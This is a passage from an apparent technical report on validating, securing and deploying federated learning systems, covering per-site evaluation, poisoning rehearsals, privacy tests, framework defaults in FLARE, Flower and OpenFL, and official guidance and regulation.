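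In the study, federated training had pushed the scores of most medical anomalies below 0.5. An operator who checked only the AUC would not have noticed, and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) even improved from 0.969 to 0.998. An operator could tell from the overall recall of 0.530 that something was wrong, but not that the model had missed 6,753 anomalies on medical devices while still working fairly well on other equipment.

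The overall AUC of 0.995 is also a poor measure of performance on the medical devices. Only about 490 of the 7,278 normal traces came from them, so 93% of the comparisons behind that AUC used a normal trace from other equipment. Among medical traces alone, the federated model's AUC was 0.940.

Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to convert a model's scores into better probabilities without changing the model. Recall on medical devices rose from 0.290 to 0.990, and they conclude that calibration can undo much of the damage.

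That conclusion is too optimistic for the medical devices. About 95% of their test traces were anomalies, so a program that always raised an alarm would have a recall of 1 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.975, the same F1 as the calibrated model. The calibrated model's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on anomalies and on normal traces, was only 0.607, down from 0.645 before calibration, so it raised false alarms on more than three quarters of the normal medical traces. The published scores imply that the pooled model raised even more false alarms, on roughly nine in ten normal traces, so its recall of 0.995 is a poor target.

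A better threshold must exist, because any model with an AUC of 0.940 has some threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.82. Finding it requires enough normal examples from the medical devices and a decision about how many false alarms staff can tolerate.

The result also depended heavily on when training stopped. Over the first five rounds, recall on medical devices was 1.000 and F1 was 0.975, the scores a model would get by always raising an alarm. Recall then fluctuated, falling to 0.003 in round 19. The final model came from round 20, when recall was 0.290.

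The study has weaknesses that make it hard to tell what caused its results. It lists one client with 113 traces in total but 3,049 in the test set, so the weight each client had in FedAvg is unclear. The model's inputs also include the proportion of anomalous events in each trace, which would partly reveal the label. The results still show that a federation needs to measure recall, false alarms and calibration at every site. Even those measurements can mislead when a site is small. At one client, the number of anomalies caught fell from seven to three, but the test set had only 12 anomalies, so much of the drop could be chance.

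### Releasing the model in stages

A model that passes these tests can still fail in use, because patients, equipment and working habits change. A cautious operator first runs the new model in shadow mode, where it makes predictions on live data but nobody acts on them, and compares its predictions with the current model's and with what happened. If the results are good, the operator releases the new model to a few sites or users, then to more, and keeps the old version ready in case performance falls below an agreed limit. In a large-scale example, Google compared two Gboard models in live use on millions of phones.

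Hospitals can't get feedback as quickly as a keyboard app. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the hospital may have to wait the full 30 days to learn whether a prediction was right. Once doctors act on the predictions, they may prevent some of the deaths the model predicted, which makes a useful model look wrong. Operators can watch for changes in the incoming data instead, but Li and colleagues caution that these changes don't consistently match losses in clinical performance. None of the 22 heart disease studies they reviewed described a complete plan for monitoring or updating the model after release.

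### Rehearsing a poisoning attack

Tests on ordinary data reveal little about backdoors. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs, a backdoor that always works lowers measured accuracy by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. The members therefore have to attack the system themselves to test for backdoors.

In a rehearsal, one site plays the attacker on a copy of the system. It might flip labels, enlarge its updates or plant a backdoor with a trigger known to the testers. The other sites run the usual defences and record how accuracy changes at each site and how often the backdoor works, preferably tracking the backdoor over many rounds, as TFLlib does. They also check whether anyone notices the attack and whether the operator can restore a clean version of the model. Ellrott and colleagues recommend writing down the response to poisoning in advance, including when to roll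 back the model and when to remove one participant's influence from it.

Rehearsing an attack is a good test of alarms, backups and staff. It can't show that the defences would stop a different attack, because adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that worked against known attacks. It also can't rule out that the finished model has backdoors whose triggers the testers don't know.

Batch effects, systematic differences in how sites collect data, can harm a model much as poisoning does. Ellrott and colleagues suggest tracing the cause by watching for changes in performance and checking which sites' data coincide with them.

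### Testing what the model remembers

In a membership-inference test, the tester takes records that were in the training data and similar ones that were not, and tries to use the model's behaviour to tell them apart. A simple version guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is unusually low. Each site can run this test on its own records without sharing them. But the two groups have to be comparable. If the training records date from 2020 and the others from 2025, the test may detect the year instead of membership.

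Average accuracy can also hide a privacy leak. Suppose a tester runs the attack on 1,000 training records and 1,000 records that weren't used in training. If the attack identifies ten training records with certainty and guesses blindly on the rest, it will be right about 50.3% of the time. That looks harmless, but ten people have lost their privacy. A better report gives the share of training records the attack identifies at a very low false-alarm rate.

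Such a test can also catch a broken privacy guarantee. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, any attack must satisfy

detection rate ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate + δ

Suppose an attack finds 30% of training records with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ignoring δ, ε must then be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. An ε of 1 would allow a detection rate of at most 2.7% at the same false-alarm rate, so if the operator claimed that value and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the guarantee is false. The server may have left out the noise, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. If an attack finds few records, that doesn't prove the guarantee is true, because a better attack may find more.

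Canaries are made-up records that testers plant in the training data to measure memorisation. For example, a tester gives one client a sentence containing a random six-digit code. After training, the tester has the model score the same sentence with each of the million possible codes, and ranks them from most to least likely. A common measure of memorisation is

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

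If the planted code ranks first, the exposure is 19.9, and there is a one-in-a-million chance of that happening by luck. A rank of 500,000 gives an exposure of 1, which is no evidence of memorisation. Testers can plant several codes and repeat some of them to measure how often a client has to type something before the model memorises it.

If the model has memorised a canary, that is clear evidence that it can leak rare text. Finding no memorisation is weaker evidence of safety, because real secrets may be easier to memorise than random digits, and an attacker may have better methods than ranking. The test also does not measure what a coordinator can read from individual updates during training. Ellrott and colleagues recommend checking this with "white hat" experiments, in which testers try to reconstruct protected fields from what the system exchanges.

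### Inviting outsiders to attack

People who build a system tend to test it against the attacks they anticipated. The UK and US governments tried to avoid this in a joint competition for privacy-preserving federated learning, which had a combined prize pool of $1.6 million according to NIST, the US standards agency. The tasks were detecting financial crime and forecasting pandemics.

UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*, a page by the UK's public research funder, describes the competition's three phases. "Blue teams" first wrote concept papers, then submitted working code to a platform that ran the federated training and evaluation. In the last phase, independent "red teams" designed and carried out privacy attacks on the finalists' systems. Under DrivenData's *Problem Description*, the competition host's rules, the attack results counted toward the blue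 teams' final ranking, so the teams had a reason to build systems that withstood attacks as well as predicted accurately.

This is better evidence than a team's own tests, because the attackers were independent and could win prizes. But the effort was modest. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* lists 13 participants in the UK red-team phase and £40,000 in prizes, out of £700,000 for the whole UK challenge. The phase tested the privacy of competition entries on a shared platform. It did not test resistance to poisoning, or systems in daily use with real staff, passwords and software updates. A company would need to repeat the exercise on its own system, and again after major changes.

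### Whether an agreed protocol exists

No agreed protocol covers all of this, and the closest documents are checklists. Ellrott and colleagues give a table of questions for each of their eleven tips, but they describe their advice as mainly about the social side of a federation. The checklist in Li and colleagues is more technical. It lists what researchers should report, including performance and calibration at each site, the threat model, any privacy budget, robustness to faulty or malicious clients, and criteria for rolling back the model. They propose it for research on heart disease. It sets no minimum scores, so a study could satisfy every item by reporting accurately that its model doesn't work.

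Medical AI in general has plenty of reporting guidelines, but *AI in Healthcare*, a summary of a review of 26 of them, concludes that no universal, high-quality standard exists. Twenty of the 26 are for preclinical or translational research rather than studies that follow a model's performance in clinical use. The European Union briefing says that distributed data needs special quality procedures, but it offers a choice of methods without setting thresholds for passing.

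Published studies fall well short of even the existing lists. Li and colleagues reviewed 22 heart disease studies and judged 18 to be at high risk of bias. Six of the 22 reported held-out-site or external validation, two fully reported calibration, and none explicitly reported a formal analysis of fairness between patient groups. Shi and colleagues found external validation in 12 of 68 studies on cancer imaging, and only six of the 68 had trained a model across a real distributed network. More than half used no privacy protection beyond keeping the data local. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a broader review, found real-world validation in five of 38 studies.

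External validation is uncommon outside federated learning too. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found it in 18.8% of studies, and *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found it in 7.6% of 264 studies. But omitting it is harder to justify in a federation, which already has several sites and can leave one out of training.

Until a standard exists, each federation has to set its own pass marks, ideally before training so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Ellrott and colleagues suggest an automatic audit that measures performance for every site and patient group and stops aggregation when the gaps exceed a preset limit. In the device study, a minimum recall of 0.9 for every type of equipment would have stopped training in round 6, when recall on medical devices fell to 0.645. The first five rounds would have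 passed even though the model was raising an alarm on nearly every medical trace, so the audit also needs a limit on false alarms.

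## What federated learning software includes and what official guidance asks for

Most organisations that use federated learning choose an existing framework instead of writing their own, so its features and default settings strongly influence which defences they use. Official guidance could push them to use more, but so far it is firm only about ordinary IT security.

### What 14 platforms offer

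Chen and colleagues, who tested backdoors under more realistic conditions, also compared the features of 14 platforms in March 2026. Nine came from companies and five from academia. They classed eight as usable in real deployments and the other six as simulators, which imitate a federation for research. Counting the features in their comparison gives:

| Feature | All 14 platforms | The 8 deployable ones |
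|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 12 | 6 |
| Secure aggregation | 7 | 5 |
| Any cryptography that could hide updates | 10 | 8 |
| Trusted execution environments | 1 | 1 |
| A robust aggregation rule | 3 | 2 |

Every deployable company platform has some cryptography that could hide updates, although Chen and colleagues point out that more than half of the company platforms lack secure aggregation. By their labels, five of the nine lack it. Two of those five list multi-party computation (cryptography that lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs), which includes secure aggregation as one kind. A third lists homomorphic encryption, and the other two are simulators, which have no real clients to protect.

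All 14 deployable platforms list FedAvg, but only two, IBM FL and Alibaba's FedScope, list a robust aggregation rule such as Krum.

The comparison classes Flower as a simulator, although Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* explains how to connect separate clients to a long-running server over encrypted connections. It also omits three platforms: FLARE, which runs the drug companies' network; OpenFL, which began at Intel; and FEDn, from Scaleout Systems. FEDn's built-in aggregation methods are FedAvg, the default, and variants that adapt the size of each step. Of the three, only OpenFL documents a robust aggregation rule, which brings the total with such a rule to four platforms out of 17.

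### Defaults in four frameworks

The next table compares four widely known frameworks, but a feature list doesn't show whether a defence is on by default or ready for production. The column for FATE, a framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, relies on Chen and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't cover how clients join.

| | FLARE | Flower | OpenFL | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting only known clients | Default | Option | On in the example configuration | Not compared |
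| Differential privacy | Option | Option, in preview | No setting in the example configuration | Not listed |
| Hiding single updates | Option, by encryption or trusted hardware | Option | Option | Option |
| Robust aggregation | None described | Option, five rules | Option, two rules | Not listed |
| Screening of single updates | None described | None listed | None listed | Not listed |

FLARE has the strictest documented default for admitting clients. An administrator gives each participant a "startup kit" containing a certificate, which is a signed digital identity. FLARE uses mutual TLS by default, according to NVIDIA's security overview for version 2.7.0. Ordinary TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts the connection and proves the server's identity, while mutual TLS also makes the client prove its own. The certificates expire after 360 days, so a long-running consortium has to renew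 them.

In the older FLARE procedure, the administrator also generated every participant's private key, so a dishonest administrator could keep copies and pose as any participant. NVIDIA's *What’s New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes an alternative in which participants create their own private keys and never share them. The administrator still approves every certificate and could approve fake participants, so companies that rely on secure aggregation still need to check that the other participants are real.

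Flower is more open by default. Its server checks the signature on each request, which stops one client from impersonating another, but it lets any client connect. To admit only known clients, the operator has to set up TLS, start the server with an extra option and register each client's public key. If the server is reachable from the internet, the default lets an attacker connect fake clients, as the PoisonedFL and MPAF attacks require. Removing a registered client is permanent, so the client needs a new key to return. This works better for dealing with a stolen key than for suspending a hospital while the coordinator investigates a possible false alarm.

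### Privacy features and their limits

FLARE offers two optional forms of differential privacy. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy in FLARE* recommends DP-SGD for the strongest protection of single records. With DP-SGD, the client clips each training example's gradient and adds noise during training. Record-level protection is also the practical choice for a small federation.

The other form is a filter that changes a finished update before it leaves the client. One filter, SVTPrivacy, adds noise and tracks the privacy budget by adding up the ε of every call. If it used 0.3 per round, the total after 100 rounds would be 30, which guarantees almost no privacy. The total is a cautious upper limit, but NVIDIA warns that it covers only the filter, not the whole training procedure, and that some single numbers get no noise.

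A second filter, PercentilePrivacy, clips the changes in the model's parameters and withholds the smallest ones, by default those below the tenth percentile. The documentation lists it under differential privacy but describes no added noise. Clipping and withholding alone can't provide a differential privacy guarantee, so a hospital using this filter could easily overestimate its protection.

FLARE also lets each site set its own rules. According to NVIDIA's overview for version 2.8.1, a hospital can require privacy filters on every update it sends, whatever the researcher who submitted the training job specified. The central server can't override this. Of the features in these frameworks, this site-level control comes closest to a default requirement, although each site decides only for itself.

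Flower's tools are less mature. Flower's *Use Differential Privacy* warns that the feature is "in a preview phase" and invites anyone who plans to use it in production with sensitive data to contact the company. The guide's sample code for clipping on the server imports the component for clipping on the client, so running it as written would produce an error. The mistake is easy to fix, but it suggests that nobody tested the example.

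Secure aggregation is easier to switch on, and in OpenFL it takes one line in the training plan, the file that holds a project's settings. OpenFL's *Secure Aggregation* lists two limits: the coordinator has to wait for every client in the round, and the developers haven't yet assessed what happens if a machine restarts. One broken computer could therefore hold up the whole federation, which may be tolerable for five hospitals but would make the feature useless for phones. The server and client logs both record when setup finishes, so each member can at least check that its own software took part.

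Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* describes two protocols, SecAgg and SecAgg+. FLARE instead uses homomorphic encryption or runs the server in a trusted execution environment.

OpenFL also supports trusted hardware and includes a tool that tests for leaks. The tool runs membership-inference attacks on every party's updates and on the shared model throughout training, according to OpenFL's *Privacy Meter* documentation, which correctly describes the results as a lower bound on the leak. Few of the validation steps in the previous section have ready-made software like this.

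### Robust aggregation is optional or missing

Flower has the widest choice of robust aggregation rules. Its index of aggregation methods, *strategy*, lists Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. The index doesn't compare them, so an operator has to learn elsewhere that Krum can ignore honest clients with unusual data.

OpenFL uses a weighted average unless the operator chooses otherwise. OpenFL's *Override Aggregation Function* also lists the median and the geometric median as options, and shows how to write new rules. One of its examples is a "clipped" average that multiplies every client's change by 0.3. This differs from norm clipping because it shrinks all updates by the same proportion. In the earlier example with honest updates of about 1 and a malicious update of 20, it would shrink the honest ones to about 0.3 and the malicious one to 6, which is still about 20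 times as large. The model would change more slowly, but the attacker would have the same share of the influence.

Another example in the same documentation gives extra weight to the client whose validation accuracy improved least. The clients measure that accuracy themselves, so a malicious one could report poor results to gain influence. Both examples are good demonstrations of how to use OpenFL's interface, but a programmer who used them as defences would get no protection from the first and would be more vulnerable with the second.

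FLARE's documentation on robust aggregation has become more accurate but less reassuring. The overview for version 2.7.0 listed "Byzantine-robust aggregation protocols" among the framework's security features without describing any, and NVIDIA had removed that line by version 2.7.2. The overview for 2.8.1 still lists poisoning and backdoors as critical concerns, but none of its six areas of protection includes a rule or filter against malicious updates.

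NVIDIA's *Data Privacy Protection* explains that the server can run filters on each client's result before aggregation. An operator could add norm clipping or a screening method there, but would have to write and test it, because the ready-made filters are for privacy.

### Which features work together

NVIDIA describes combining differential privacy with homomorphic encryption, trusted hardware or secure aggregation. These combinations make sense because they protect both the updates and the finished model.

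Robust aggregation rules are harder to combine with other protections. Flower includes both Krum and secure aggregation, but an operator can't simply switch on both, because Krum needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Flower's differential privacy tools involve a similar choice between clipping on the server, which rules out secure aggregation, and clipping on the clients, which a malicious client can skip. According to Flower's guide, the server has less control when the clients do the clipping.

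Adding differential privacy to a robust rule can also produce a false guarantee. Flower provides a wrapper that adds clipping and noise to another aggregation method. Its settings include the number of clients in the round, which helps determine how much noise a mean needs. In the earlier example with 101 clients, a median needed about 100 times as much noise. If an operator put the wrapper around a median and the wrapper scaled the noise for a mean, the software would run normally, but the privacy budget calculated from its settings would be wrong. Flower's guide uses FedAvg in its examples and doesn't warn about this.

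A company can therefore build a reasonable privacy system from existing parts, especially with FLARE. But switching on every feature won't by itself protect against both a curious coordinator and malicious clients.

### Security flaws in the frameworks themselves

An attacker who exploits a software flaw may not need to poison data or model updates. Before version 2.1.4, FLARE used Pickle, a common Python data format whose files can contain instructions that run when a program opens them. According to the public vulnerability record CVE-2022-34668, an attacker on the network could use this to run code on a FLARE system without logging in. An attacker with that much control of the server could read updates or replace the model, regardless of the aggregation rule.

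NVIDIA has since replaced Pickle with its own format, FOBS, for messages between server and clients. FOBS accepts only registered data types. The notes for FLARE 2.8.0 also describe safer handling of archives, stricter permissions on private key files and stronger checks on jobs, but in terms too general for an operator to tell how urgent the upgrade is.

FATE had a different kind of flaw in versions up to 1.4.2. According to CVE-2020-25459, a mistake in one of its methods for training decision trees let attackers read sensitive information during training. Encrypting the connections would not have protected against another participant, because the training procedure itself revealed too much.

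These two old records don't show that FLARE and FATE are less secure than other frameworks. A framework with no published flaws may have had fewer people looking for them.

FLARE has another risk because researchers submit jobs whose code runs at each site, where the private data is held. A malicious or careless researcher could write code that sends records out disguised as model parameters. FLARE lets sites restrict who may submit jobs and what those jobs may do, and it can check for unsafe components before a job starts. When sites run jobs in Docker or Kubernetes, which isolate programs from one another, version 2.8.0 can also limit each job to its own study's datasets. These controls matter as much as secure aggregation, because hiding updates from the coordinator doesn't protect records that the training code can copy.

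NVIDIA distributes FLARE under an open-source licence "as is", without accepting liability for defects. Operators who want formal support can buy it from other companies. Either way, somebody has to follow security notices and install updates at every site.

### Firm advice on ordinary IT security

The most practical official advice comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Its *Privacy and Security Controls*, part of a 2026 guide to federated learning, pairs each threat with a control. Every client "should authenticate" with its own certificate or an equally strong identity, and the coordinator "should reject" unknown or revoked clients. The guide also advises operators not to rely only on a list of permitted network addresses.

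FLARE's default mode fits this advice well, but Flower's doesn't because it accepts unknown clients. Operators who use Flower could follow the advice by turning on the stricter mode.

GovTech Singapore also sets out what even a pilot should log:

- who took part, and which clients dropped out;
- when each round started and ended;
- the configuration, including whether secure aggregation and differential privacy were on;
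- where the system stored copies of the model.

These records would help investigate why a model suddenly got worse, and keeping them doesn't require storing individual updates. They can't prove that the server added noise correctly, because an operator who skipped the noise could also falsify the log.

For the software, the guide recommends fixed versions of every dependency, scans for known flaws, and signed containers (packages holding a program and everything it needs), with the signature checked before each deployment. The signature check would stop an intruder from quietly replacing the training program, but it wouldn't catch mistakes in a signed program. Fixed versions also keep their old flaws until somebody updates them.

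### Conditional advice on privacy

Advice on privacy mostly depends on a risk assessment. GovTech Singapore tells operators to use secure aggregation where the coordinator shouldn't see individual updates, and to apply DP-SGD "where needed". It sets no maximum for the privacy budget, ε, but says operators should calculate the expected value, explain why it suits the data, measure its effect on accuracy, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Operators who leave out differential privacy should document why other controls are enough.

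That last instruction is close to a default requirement, but an operator who uses differential privacy could choose an ε of 50 and still follow the guide by writing down a justification. A reviewer would have to judge whether the justification made sense.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar approach in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post on the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit blog. The ICO advises organisations to assess whether an attacker could learn about people from single updates, from changes in the model over time or from the finished model. If so, they "should combine" federated learning with other privacy technologies. The ICO also recommends a motivated intruder test, which asks whether a determined person could identify someone from the information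 available. Adding noise isn't automatically enough, because the operator has to add the right amount.

The European Union briefing, which the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote with the Spanish data protection agency, warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. Organisations have to assess case by case whether the updates and the model contain personal data. If they do, data protection law applies to them even though the original records never moved. The briefing names encryption, secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy as possible safeguards, but cautions that no privacy technology is "a silver bullet" and that ordinary security measures remain necessary.

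A case-by-case approach is reasonable because a keyboard app and a consortium of nine hospitals need different amounts of noise. But it gives an inexperienced hospital little help in deciding whether its ε is acceptable. It also makes weak choices hard to challenge, since two organisations can reach opposite conclusions from the same guidance.

The British post and the European briefing also have less authority than their publishers' names suggest. The ICO presents its post as reflections on a competition in which it mentored teams. The European briefing is explicitly not a policy position of the Data Protection Supervisor. Both explain how to comply with binding privacy laws, but neither adds new duties.

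### Conflicting advice on poisoning

Official guidance is least settled on how to handle malicious updates. GovTech Singapore tells operators to monitor statistics about the updates and "consider robust aggregation". It recognises that secure aggregation doesn't stop poisoned updates, but doesn't explain how a coordinator could monitor updates that secure aggregation hides.

European and US agencies disagree about how well the defences work. The European briefing states that detecting outliers among the updates can usually mitigate data poisoning. It calls active defences, which find and remove poisoned updates, the most promising trend. NIST (2025), in its reference work on attacks against machine learning, warns that motivated attackers can design updates that bypass robust aggregation. Clipping and differential privacy may reduce the damage, but they usually lower accuracy and don't give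 complete protection.

The earlier experiments with disguised updates support NIST's view. The European advice may work for faulty sensors and crude attacks, which are probably more common, but an operator who expects a determined attacker shouldn't rely on it.

NIST also notes that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, although an attacker can make a backdoor last longer by using parameters that the model rarely needs. Backdoors are therefore less likely to last in large phone fleets, where a device may train only once, than in consortia, where a dishonest member can refresh its backdoor in every round.

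The same publication describes three documented cases of poisoning outside research. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify a family of ransomware. None of the three systems used federated learning, but all of them kept learning from what outsiders sent, as a federated keyboard model may also do. The cases show that people do attempt poisoning when it takes little effort and they have something to gain.

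The ICO lists manipulation of the model among the risks to assess, but its remedy is to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies, most of which don't stop a malicious client. None of the four bodies names a robust aggregation rule to use or says what share of malicious clients a system should withstand.

### Formal standards

Existing formal standards don't settle these questions, though a formal standard could settle some of them. IEEE 3652.1, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2020, describes an architecture for federated learning and how to apply it. IEEE classes it as a guide, which suggests possible approaches, rather than a full standard, which contains mandatory requirements. A buyer could ask a supplier to follow it, but that would provide little evidence of whether the system resists poisoning.

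In March 2025, NIST finalised SP 800-226, a more specialised document on differential privacy. Readers can use it to evaluate a claimed guarantee by checking, for example, whether the guarantee protects a single record or a whole person, and who has to be trusted with the raw data. These are the right questions to ask a supplier who advertises a small ε. The document provides guidelines but doesn't set a maximum ε.

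The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on two documents about AI in general, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats and ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy. Both were still drafts in 2025, and as guidance they would not impose requirements on their own.

European standards will matter more because companies can use them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted for the Act, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission wanted these standards in 2025, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC fell behind. Without an accepted standard on cybersecurity, a company has to make its own case that its defences are good enough.

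### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on confidentiality and attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning). This is the strongest official text on poisoning because it creates a legal duty, but it lets companies choose which defences to use.

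The Act's wording also fits federated learning poorly. In the Act, "model poisoning" means attacks on pre-trained components, such as a public model that a company downloads and trains further, not manipulated updates from clients. A client can send a manipulated update without altering the training data, so neither of the Act's two descriptions clearly covers this attack.

A more general sentence in the article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves. That should cover an intruder who takes over a hospital's computer, but it may not cover a consortium member, who has permission to take part. The general duty of robustness probably covers attacks by members, but a standard or a court would have to confirm that.

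Article 10 also requires training data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A federation would need local checks and results from every site to show that it complies.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, but one that detects financial fraud or predicts the next word on a keyboard isn't. The drug companies' protein models probably aren't either, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Much of the federated learning in use today therefore falls outside Article 15.

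An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, also postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported that month that they will start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital's legal reasons to defend a federated model come mainly from data protection and medical device law.

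The table shows the state of the software and the strength of the official advice for each control. "Firm" means that an agency tells operators they should use the control, "conditional" means that the advice depends on a risk assessment, and "weak" means that agencies only suggest the control or disagree about its value.

| Defence | In the four frameworks | Official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections and known clients | Default in FLARE, on in OpenFL's example, option in Flower | Firm |
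| Logs and signed software | Audit logs in FLARE; signing is mostly up to the operator | Firm |
| Secure aggregation | Option in Flower, OpenFL and FATE; FLARE uses encryption or trusted hardware | Conditional |
| Differential privacy | Option in FLARE, preview in Flower | Conditional, with no maximum ε |
| Trusted execution environments | Option in FLARE and OpenFL | Weak: one possible safeguard among several |
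| Robust aggregation | Option in Flower and OpenFL | Weak: "consider" it, but attackers can bypass it |
| Update screening | No ready-made method | Weak: European and US agencies disagree |
| Leak tests | Built into OpenFL | Firm where updates or the model could reveal data |
| Data checks | Mostly up to the operator | Firm in principle, with few pass marks; a legal duty for high-risk systems from December 2027 |

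## What keeps the defences out of industrial deployments

Software exists for most of these defences, but that doesn't show who uses it. Outside the large phone platforms, few federated systems train on real data across separate organisations, and there is little public evidence about how they are secured. The available evidence suggests that practical obstacles such as cost, skills and contracts limit adoption at least as much as weaknesses in the defences do.

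### How many systems are real

The best counts come from medicine, where researchers regularly publish systematic reviews. Teo, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 612 articles published up to August 2023. Only 5.2% of them, about 32, described a real-life application, and most of the articles were proofs of concept. Newer reviews cover narrower fields and use different tests of what is real:

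| Review | Articles | Test | Articles that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | 612 on healthcare | Real-life application | About 32 (5%) |
| *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* | 38 on healthcare and ethics | Real-world clinical deployment or validation | 5 (13%) |
| Li and colleagues | 22 on heart disease | Data from several real sites | 9 (41%) |
| Shi and colleagues | 68 on cancer imaging | Training across a real distributed network | 6 (9%) |

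These figures don't show that real use rose from 5% to 41%. Researchers can collect data from several hospitals, pool them on one computer and simulate a federation. Such a study would meet the criterion used for heart disease but not the one used for cancer imaging. Shi and colleagues found 32 studies that simulated a federation with each original site as a client. Counting those as real would raise their figure from 9% to as much as 56%. The ethics review also excluded 74 articles for lacking clinical validation, which probably raised its percentage.

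*Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) proposes a six-level scale to prevent this confusion. At Level 1, researchers split one dataset into simulated hospitals. At Level 2, they pool data from several real sites before splitting it again. Real federation begins at Level 3, where each institution keeps its own data but people still set up and start the training by hand. Level 4 adds standard data formats and more automation, and at Level 5 the model learns continuously inside live clinical systems.

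A Level 3 study can still be a pilot that ran once, so even the six cancer studies aren't evidence of six systems in daily operation. All of these reviews also count articles instead of systems, so they can miss a federation that a company has run for years without publishing anything, and can include ten simulations from one research group.

For other industries, the evidence comes mainly from interviews. The 2025 comparison of cross-silo research with practice drew on 21 interviews with people involved in cross-silo projects. In *Is Federated Learning Ready for Business?*, Müller (2025) interviewed decision makers in traditional industries about the factors that would lead them to adopt federated learning. Companies that specialise in the method then rated those factors by importance and difficulty. Müller notes that little was known about how organisations in traditional industries see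 the technology.

Even less is known about what practitioners think of the attacks. netidee's *Designing a study to ask AI practitioners about privacy risk* (2026), a researcher's post about preparing interviews with practitioners, notes that many papers describe privacy attacks but few researchers ask the people who run AI systems whether the attacks matter in practice. Interviews with a few dozen people can identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is.

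### Banks, hospitals, drug companies and factories

The best documented case in finance is a proof of concept. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether banks could detect more fraud by training a model together. The team came from NVIDIA, the security company DeepTempo and three banks: J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada. The experiment, however, used five simulated banks, each with 200,000 invented transactions, of which about 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent.

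The researchers created four kinds of fraud, such as a large payment from a new account or sudden activity on a dormant one. No simulated bank saw all four kinds in training. Models trained at a single bank averaged an F1 score of 0.643, compared with 0.903 for federated training and 0.925 for pooled data. The gain came mostly from learning about frauds that a bank had never seen. The frauds that real banks see probably overlap more, so real banks might gain less.

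The experiment used ordinary security controls, including a signed FLARE startup kit for each site, containers for the software, and a dashboard showing the model's performance at every site. The team also tested differential privacy but left secure aggregation for later. It did not test poisoning because it assumed every bank was honest. Roth and colleagues recommend a shadow-mode pilot on real transactions as a next step, so the system is still some way from blocking payments.

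Hospitals have gone further with infrastructure. Shi and colleagues describe TheODen, an open-source framework that its developers ran across three German university hospitals with different hardware and network conditions. The shared models learned to outline tissue in microscope images, with overlap scores of about 0.76 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The project shows that training can work over real hospital networks, but because it used two existing research datasets, it is weaker evidence that hospitals would agree to train on their own patients' records.

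The drug companies' network is closer to regular production, because competitors trained on their own confidential structures. Its security approvals and certificates block outsiders but wouldn't stop an approved company from sending a harmful update. FLARE's documentation describes no ready-made rule that would do so.

Evidence from factories is much weaker. The closest example is the anomaly-detection study in which some clients held data from industrial equipment. It measured how many anomalies the model caught, so it can't show how a working plant would authenticate its machines, update their software or respond to a suspicious client.

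### What encryption adds to the computing bill

Zorz (2026) reported in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* that encryption could increase the computation for federated training by 1,200%. The figure comes from *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026), a summary of a doctoral project at Istanbul Technical University. Yüksel divided a public dataset of 21,799 heart recordings among simulated hospitals and used homomorphic encryption to hide their updates from the server.

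The overhead depended on how the data were divided. The last column below shows how long a ten-hour training run would take if its duration grew in proportion to the computation:

| How the simulated hospitals divided the data | Extra computation | A ten-hour run becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 13 hours |
| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | About 56 hours |
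| Different patients, plus one site with heart measurements for everyone | 58% | About 16 hours |
| A mixed division in which one site also runs the server and holds the outcomes | 1,200% | 130 hours |

Most of the consortia discussed so far resemble the first row, because each member holds the same kind of data about different patients or molecules, so 30% is the more relevant figure for them. The 1,200% figure is a concern for projects whose members hold different information about the same people, such as a bank and a hospital that want to link their records. Zorz notes that the hospitals were simulated, and expects that the messier data and networks of real hospitals would tend to increase the overhead.

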